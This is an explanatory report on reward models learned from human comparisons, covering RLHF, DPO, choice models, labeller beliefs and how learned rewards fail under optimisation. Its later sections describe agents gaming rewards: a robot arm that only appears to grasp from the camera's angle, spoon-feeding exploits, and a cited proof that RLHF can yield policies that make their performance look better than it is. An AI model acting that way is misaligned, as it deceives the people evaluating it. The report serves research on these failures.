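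The loss depends on the return of a whole segment, so it pushes the reward for every step in that segment equally. If a robot stumbles and then leaps forward, and a person prefers this clip to another, the loss pushes up the reward for stumbling as much as the reward for leaping. Only further comparisons in which one occurs without the other can separate the two rewards. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) calls this the temporal credit assignment problem.

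Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. If the two segments are equally long, adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them. A negative reward from such a model shows only that the behaviour scored below average, not that people disliked it.

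### Choosing which pairs to show

Asking people about many pairs would barely improve the reward model, because it already predicts their choice reliably. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and trained the agent on the average of their rewards. To choose new pairs to show people, the program drew ten times as many as it needed, used each model to predict which item in a pair a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

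Suppose the three models give the first segment of one pair a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being preferred, and all give the first segment of another pair a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the program picks the first pair because the models disagree about it, and an answer will show which of them is wrong. All three models predict that people would be split on the second pair, so another answer is unlikely to change much.

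Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and report that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They write that a program would ideally choose the question whose answer would be most useful. Several earlier methods tried to do something similar. Wirth and colleagues describe one that chooses the pair expected to change the program's beliefs most, and another that looks for a new trajectory likely to beat the best one so far. Wirth and colleagues found no exhaustive comparison of such methods. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a program chose the questions expected to yield the most information about the user's preferences. Users rated its results above those from random questions about twice as often as the reverse, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

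### Preference learning before deep networks

Most of the methods that Wirth and colleagues review do not use deep neural networks, and some do not learn a reward function. One of these searches directly for policies whose trajectories resemble the preferred ones, which requires a meaningful measure of distance between trajectories. Another trains a classifier for every pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state, then combines their predictions by voting.

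The most common approach was to learn a utility function, the survey's name for what this report calls a reward model, as a weighted sum:

$$U(\tau)=\theta^{\top}\psi(\tau)$$

Here an expert chooses the trajectory features ψ(τ) in advance, and the program learns only their weights θ. When the features suit the task, few comparisons may be enough. Simulated test problems such as balancing a pole typically took 5 to 40 comparisons.

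Real applications were more demanding. In one, a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, standing or running, and its performance levelled off after 80 policy updates. Another project took its preferences from databases of professional chess games, in which commentators mark moves as good or dubious and positions as better for one side. With 15 features and 2.12 million preferences, the resulting program came close to a nearly optimal hand-made evaluation function.

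A person can read a list of 15 weights, but somebody has to know which 15 features matter. Wirth and colleagues regard this need for expertise as one of the main obstacles to wider use. Christiano and colleagues removed it by having a deep network learn from raw observations, such as the pixels of an Atari screen, but nobody could read the reward function it learned. Their method needed roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, but the human time rose less than tenfold because people watched short clips instead of whole trajectories.

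### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They also removed clues to the goal from the environment. They blacked out the score in the Atari games, and in both sets of tasks they let episodes continue after the agent failed, because an agent can learn from an episode's ending that something went wrong.

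The first set consisted of eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk or keeping a pendulum upright. Contractors made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated labeller's to equally efficient.

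Some learned rewards were better for training than the built-in ones. Agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better on average than agents trained with the built-in reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success, as a well-chosen shaping reward does. In a task with a four-legged robot, Ant, human answers led to clearly better performance than simulated ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the hand-written bonus for standing upright.

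The second set, seven Atari games, was harder. People answered 5,500 questions per game. The table compares the results with those of agents trained on the real score.

| Game | Result of learning from comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to the real score with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came near in the end with simulated answers, but learned more slowly; with human answers, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
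| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched it |
| Enduro | Human answers beat the real score |

In most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car and so rarely earns points. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing for people to judge.

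People took three to five seconds per answer on average, so an experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because each comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs.

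The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300, an agent playing the racing game Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the agents.

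"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers. Comparing single frames instead of clips made learning much less efficient in the robotics tasks. Gathering all the comparisons at the start of training worked particularly badly, because the reward model saw only the behaviour of an untrained agent and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The simulated labeller made no errors, so human mistakes can't have been the cause. The problem was that the comparisons didn't cover the new situations the agent reached as it improved. This kind of difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

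### Scoring whole responses from language models

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. Their policy was a version of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, which received a prompt x and wrote a response y. The reward model started as a copy of that model with a new final layer that produced one number, r(x, y), for the whole response. People chose the best of four responses instead of two, because once they had read the prompt, judging extra responses took little more effort. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case with four terms in the denominator.

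Text adds a difficulty. A language model already writes fairly coherent sentences, and training on the reward alone could destroy that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, ρ:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy π has become 20 times as likely as ρ to give a certain response, and β is 0.1, the response loses 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30 points. This is a moderate deduction, because the researchers had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's responses had a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

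The penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in tasks where people judged only its style. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets training with the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference and argues that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

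Five thousand human choices were enough to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original for 88% of the cheerful continuations and 86% of the descriptive ones. Having people judge newer responses from the policy in training, as well as responses from the original model, made no difference for these tasks, but it did for summarising news articles and Reddit posts. With 60,000 choices, labellers preferred the summarising model trained on fresh responses to the one trained only on the original model's responses about two thirds of the time. Constantly collecting new responses complicated the software and made label quality hard to control, so Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches.

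The summaries also showed how much depends on the labellers. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for the Reddit posts. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Agreement was also low. When choosing among four responses, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers only 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

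This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually first train the language model on good examples of the task, then fit a reward model to people's choices between its responses, and finally train the policy on that reward with the penalty.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the penalised objective. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it is

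$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the original model with its probabilities tilted towards responses with high rewards, and a smaller β means a stronger tilt. Suppose that only two responses are possible, the original model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 3 and 1, and β is 1. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

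In practice, Z(x) is too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. In the example, β ln(π/ρ) is ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 for the first response and ln(0.12/0.5) = −1.43 for the second. These values preserve the difference of 2 between the original rewards, 3 and 1, but not the rewards themselves.

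A program can therefore put these logarithms straight into the cross-entropy loss. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push where the current policy ranks the two wrongly. The program never has to generate new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, this shortcut rules out no reward function, apart from differences that affect all responses to a prompt equally. With models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as ordinary RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

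Anyone can still compute the reward for a given response as β ln(π/ρ). But this implicit reward consists of the policy's own probabilities, so developers can no longer separate what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. They also have no separate reward model to examine before they train the policy.

An implicit reward also generalises differently from a separate one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models. They then measured how often each type gave the better of two unseen responses the higher reward. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but about as accurate or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They argue that a separate reward model works from the network's internal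 representation of a response, which is similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends more on the exact words. Training that raises the implicit reward for one response may therefore leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

### Current uses

In recent sources, the main practical use of reward models is with language models. According to Razin and colleagues, developers often use reward models to judge responses, both in the later stages of training and when a finished model is answering questions. Some reward models assess the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution as well as complete responses. DPO is now a standard alternative in textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which points out that a poorly trained reward model can badly damage the policy.

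In robotics and other control tasks, researchers are still changing the basic method. *PAWS* (2026) is designed to reduce the distribution shift that arises when a model is fitted to segments but used to reward single steps. It learns from preferences how good each action is, but updates the policy on whole segments. *SP3O* (2026) drops the reward model, as DPO does, and estimates the difference in return between two segments directly from people's preferences.

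## Does learning from preferences remove the design problem or move it?

Someone who compares two clips of a robot doesn't have to write a formula, balance its weights or know anything about reinforcement learning. This matters because the people who understand a task best often cannot write a reward for it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) explains that in applied projects, a domain expert usually states preferences and constraints, and a practitioner has to turn them into a reward function. Preference learning automates that translation, but somebody has to set up the program, and a poor decision in the setup can spoil a learned reward just as a bad weight spoils a hand-written one.

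### What the designer still decides

The designer chooses what information the reward model receives. If a reward model for driving receives only the car's speed and its position in the lane, no number of human comparisons will teach it to penalize passing cyclists too closely. When people reject clips of close passes, the model can only attribute those choices to speed or position.

The designer also decides which behaviours people compare. Muslimani and colleagues warn that examples taken from only one part of the environment may not reveal that a reward is wrong elsewhere. They suggest taking examples from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the behaviours differ visibly.

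Short clips narrow down which steps a person liked, but the person has to guess what would have happened next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories to avoid this guessing, even though that makes it harder to work out which steps led to the person's preference.

Developers of language models also have to make decisions about labellers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists these decisions: how many people to ask, whether they should represent the wider population, which criteria they should apply, how to check their answers, and whether to average out their disagreements. It finds that developers make these decisions in very different ways and often give little or no justification.

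Even routine-looking data cleaning can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data. The majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked.

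### Summed reward and regret

The designer must also assume a model of how people choose between segments. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula and scored each segment by the sum of its rewards, as most later work has done. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, proposes using regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.

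If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^{*}(s_{\text{start}})-\big[G(\sigma)+V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

Here G(σ) is the sum of the rewards in the segment, and V*(s) is the highest return an agent can collect from state s onwards. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and starts five steps away, so V* is −5. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. In another it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be split evenly. The regret of the first segment is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the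 first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98.

The two models can also favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash, and another car that escapes the same danger with a scrape. Only the second car has lost points, so the summed-reward model favours the first, while the regret model favours the second. When luck plays a part, regret compares the expected results of actions instead of their actual results. The summed-reward model favours someone who bought a winning lottery ticket over someone who bought none, but the regret model counts buying the ticket as a mistake even if it won.

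To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited participants online for a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for most moves. Participants learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

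Both choice models were given the game's true rewards and tested on how well they predicted people's choices. Guessing 50–50 gives an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57 for the option a person actually chose. The regret model fits better, but neither comes close to fully explaining the choices. The values of the start and end states also influenced choices when the difference in summed reward was held constant, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

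The researchers then hid the true rewards and learned them from the choices. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, its learned rewards produced worse driving than random actions, so the selection of pairs mattered at least as much here as the choice model.

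To use regret, a program needs to know the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers. Finding this takes a lot of computation, and Knox and colleagues approximated it from a prepared set of policies. The model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible in tasks they don't know well. *SP3O* argues that this presupposes too much knowledge of how the environment works, and proposes an intermediate model that considers what may follow a segment but requires less of the labeller.

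The dispute has mattered less for language models because developers usually treat a whole response as a single step, which makes the choice models largely equivalent. It matters more when people or programs judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may prefer a partial line of reasoning that has earned no reward yet, because they expect it to lead to a good answer.

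### When means become ends

If people look ahead and the program learning their preferences assumes that they don't, it will reward behaviour that is only useful for getting something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

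They prove that the standard method can make this mistake systematically. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and judge each by its reward plus everything they expect to follow. With unlimited data, a program that assumes people judge by summed reward will learn the expected future value of each state instead of its reward. Longer segments produce a mixture of the two.

Such a mixture can help, as in the robot experiments where learned rewards guided training better than the built-in ones. It can also lead to the worst possible outcome. For example, a task might have three states: a waiting state worth 0, a preparatory state worth −1 per step, and a goal worth 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state and needs 100 steps on average to leave it. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. If people liked clips ending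 in the preparatory state, the learned reward might give that state +1 instead of −1. A full round would then earn about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state would earn 1 per step. The agent would therefore stay there forever and, by the true reward, lose a point every step.

The example requires a goal that the agent can rarely revisit and a preparatory state where it can remain indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues show that, under these conditions, even a slight confusion of means and ends produces the same result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. An earlier proposal, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), includes people's expectations in the choice model and shows that a program can then infer their goals even if those expectations are wrong.

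### Changing the answers to fit the model

Designers can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants the sum or the regret of each segment, which is possible only when the true reward is already known. They taught others to calculate one of these quantities before choosing. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

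The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended model, and whether the rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's rewards.

| Intervention | Aimed at summed reward | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Choices moved; better rewards | Choices moved; better rewards |
| Training in the same game | Choices moved; worse rewards | Choices moved; better rewards |
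| Training, then a new game | Choices moved; better rewards | No clear change in choices; better rewards |
| Rewording the question | Choices moved slightly; better rewards | Shift too small to be significant; better rewards |

The worse rewards in the second row show that getting labellers to follow a preference model is not enough. People followed the summed-reward model closely, but their answers were compatible with reward functions that lead to quite different behaviour. Regret was harder to teach, and participants who applied it in a new game reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect fatigue, but they also note that untrained people already answered much as the regret model predicts, which left less room for training to change their answers.

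The first intervention had around 40 people per group, but the rest of these results come from groups of nine or ten. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test. When they added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, rewording the question had no significant effect in the intended direction. One question, designed to make people consider where the van ended up, significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

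People can also disagree with a score they are shown. In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's return displayed above it to help them decide close cases. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

### What labellers believe and what they can see

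Any model of choices about the future depends on what people think will happen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A labeller who trusts the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. A less skilful car trained on that preference may drive off the edge. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. Its simulations showed that labellers often do better not to assume a perfect agent.

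People can also be wrong about the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates, who helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Some participants read that the ground was stable, others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants could not check what they had been told.

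Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. The researchers measured how close this feedback came to the best routes for stable or slippery ground. People who read that the ground was stable gave lower ratings for the risk of slipping and favoured the routes that suit stable ground. The change in perceived risk alone accounted for a shift in feedback of about 0.46 standard deviations, with no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. The instructions also had an effect that the risk ratings don't explain, which may come partly from compliance.

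The trial measured feedback but not the rewards a program would learn from it. A program that assumes everyone understands the environment correctly would likely mistake a needless detour for a preference for long routes. Switching from comparisons to corrections would not help, because a person's false belief about the environment affects both.

A labeller with accurate beliefs may still lack the information needed to judge an action. Christiano illustrated this in 2016 with an example about plagiarism. An agent that has to draw an original picture copies an existing one and alters it a little. The agent needs to look at only one picture, but an evaluator would have to consider every possible source to detect the copying. Even an evaluator much smarter than the agent may fail, because the agent has information about how it made the picture that the evaluator lacks. The process contains evidence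 that the finished picture does not. If evaluators can't distinguish copies from originals, they will reward both alike, and a reward model fitted to their judgements will do the same.

In reply, Christiano proposed letting the evaluator see how the agent arrived at its action. If the agent looked up a painting while it was drawing, designers can show the evaluator which one. This is harder if the agent reproduces a painting it memorised during training. Designers could then train the agent to explain itself, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the pictures it was trained on. Christiano noted that this conflicts with training the agent to get high ratings, because an honest explanation will sometimes lower them. Explanations therefore need their own training method, which he left as an open problem.

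In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that when evaluators see only part of what happens, under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to unnecessary lengths to impress the evaluators, or both.

### Guiding hand-tuning or replacing it

Designers can also use people's choices to check a hand-written reward, without learning a new one. Muslimani and colleagues devised a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how far a reward function and a person agree about which behaviours are better:

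$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but a sensible person would rank it below. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky car) form six pairs, and the reward and the person agree on five of them. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by six gives a score of about 0.67. One weakness of this score is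 that it weights every pair equally, so it drops only modestly for a disagreement about whether a dangerous car should be on the road.

In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the grid world of hunger and thirst. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the numbers, and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC score. Designing a reward is harder than choosing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC score after every change.

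Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score, and in 20% when the designer had not. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the results within them varied widely. The spread in the group without the score is about what would result if one designer nearly always succeeded and four nearly always failed. Participants with the score found the work less demanding but adjusted their weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 without it.

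The researchers therefore let a program find the weights. The TAC score changes in jumps, when a pair switches from disagreement to agreement, which makes it unsuitable for gradual adjustment. Their version for learning, Soft-TAC, smooths the jumps:

$$\text{loss}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in return. When the model is badly wrong about a pair, this loss levels off, so the model soon stops learning from an answer it cannot fit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, such an answer continues to influence the model. Levelling off helps if the answer was a mistake, but it may also cause the model to ignore a correct answer about an unusual case. The loss function is therefore another design decision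 that affects whose answers count.

Soft-TAC, learning from the same 148 comparisons, produced landers that reached the pad in 70% of attempts. That was about as often as the landers of practitioners who had used the score, and significantly more often than the landers of practitioners who had not. Landers trained with cross-entropy reached the pad in 50% of attempts, which was not significantly different from Soft-TAC's result, and those trained with the game's own hand-written reward reached it in 100%. So learning saved the labour of tuning, but people had still supplied the eight features, and a well-made formula still worked better than either approach.

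Muslimani and colleagues also tried Soft-TAC without hand-chosen features, training neural networks on human ratings that they had converted into comparisons. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, agents earned about 1,011 points with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

Their largest test used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by lap time instead of having people judge clips, and the program learned a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight from the default of 1.0 to 7.0, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. The agents' average lap times were 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

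To teach an aggressive and a timid driving style, researchers labelled 118 pairs according to measures such as collisions and driving off the track. Soft-TAC then learned two weights, while the others kept their hand-set values. For the aggressive style, it set the collision penalty close to zero and the overtaking weight at 2.7. For the timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and the collision penalty at 2.4, nearly five times the default. The aggressive agents collided more, left the track more often and finished in better positions than the timid ones.

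## How do learned reward models fail when an agent optimises them?

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour like the examples people compared. Training then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour unlike any of those examples. Some of it scores highly because it is good, and some because the model's score is too high. Optimisation finds these overestimates first because it seeks high scores, so the agent learns bad behaviour that is scored too high and misses good behaviour that is scored too low.

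### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case. Suppose the modelled reward X̂ is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both X and Z are normally distributed with an average of zero. Behaviour with a modelled reward of x̂ then has an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

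If the errors vary as much as the true rewards, the fraction is one half. Behaviour that the model scores at 4 is then worth 2 on average, and behaviour it scores at 6 is worth 3. On average, the agent does worse than the model predicts, but a higher score still means better behaviour.

Something else must make the true reward fall, and Gao and colleagues expect that it is mostly the model's errors, which grow as the agent moves away from the training data. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison the labellers made. The reward model learns to reward length, but the data don't show where the benefit ends. An agent that optimises this reward soon writes answers longer than any the labellers read, and at some point the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues call it overoptimisation when further optimisation of the modelled reward lowers the true one.

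The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it on video. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same angle would not have helped, because the evaluators lacked the information to tell a real grasp from an apparent one, as in Christiano's plagiarism example.

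Gao and colleagues distinguish between reward models that fail to match the labels and labels that fail to match what people want. Experiments with a simulated labeller measure only the first problem, because the labeller's answers are correct by definition.

### Rewarding what merely accompanied success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can predict preferences very well, yet an agent trained on it can still be useless. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated behaviour of varying quality by replacing none, some or all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then compared all 52,326 pairs among 324 trajectories, using each task's known reward to decide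 which trajectory was better.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the failing policy received a learned reward of 277 and the successful one received 124.

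The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. The reward model had learned to reward a low signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, rather than a short distance. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, or 10 cm behind it, the distance is 10, 0 or 10 cm, but the signed difference is 10, 0 or −10 cm, so the position behind the head gets the highest reward of the three. In the reaching task, fast movement had accompanied high reward slightly more often than not, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

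A learned reward model can reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data, which researchers call causal confusion. An agent can make a similar mistake even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

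Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the confusion worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant input. When the simulated labeller made occasional mistakes, the reward model's test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. Missing information harmed performance even more. When the feeding reward model received no data about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

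A larger reward network did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward more closely on its training data but less closely in the situations that agents reached during their own training.

The researchers chose these tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the success rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends mostly on its speed, the reward learned from 780 comparisons was wrong, but those learned from 7,140 or more were roughly right. Causal confusion is probably less of a risk when the true reward is simple and its main feature is clear in the data.

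Two common remedies failed in these experiments. One penalised the agent for behaving unlike the reward model's training data. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the agent's later behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. Agents found ways to exploit the classifier too, and performance got worse. The classifier was not trained on the agent's new behaviour, so updating it as the agent changed might have worked better.

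The other remedy was to collect fresh comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, the program took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older ones, and continued training the reward model and the agent. The policy remained poor even though the reward model still predicted preferences accurately. Tien and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, but it shows that fresh data do not always fix causal confusion, although Christiano and colleagues had found them essential in their tasks.

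### Training a new agent on an old reward

When an agent and its reward model learn together, new comparisons can correct an error soon after the agent starts to exploit it. The agent may therefore end up behaving well even if the reward model is accurate only for the behaviour that agent showed during training. To test for this, researchers can freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model no longer received new feedback.

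McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem more systematically. In the HalfCheetah running task, a simulated labeller answered 2,000 comparisons while the first agent trained for one to eight million steps. For each length of training, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. As the first agent's training got longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse.

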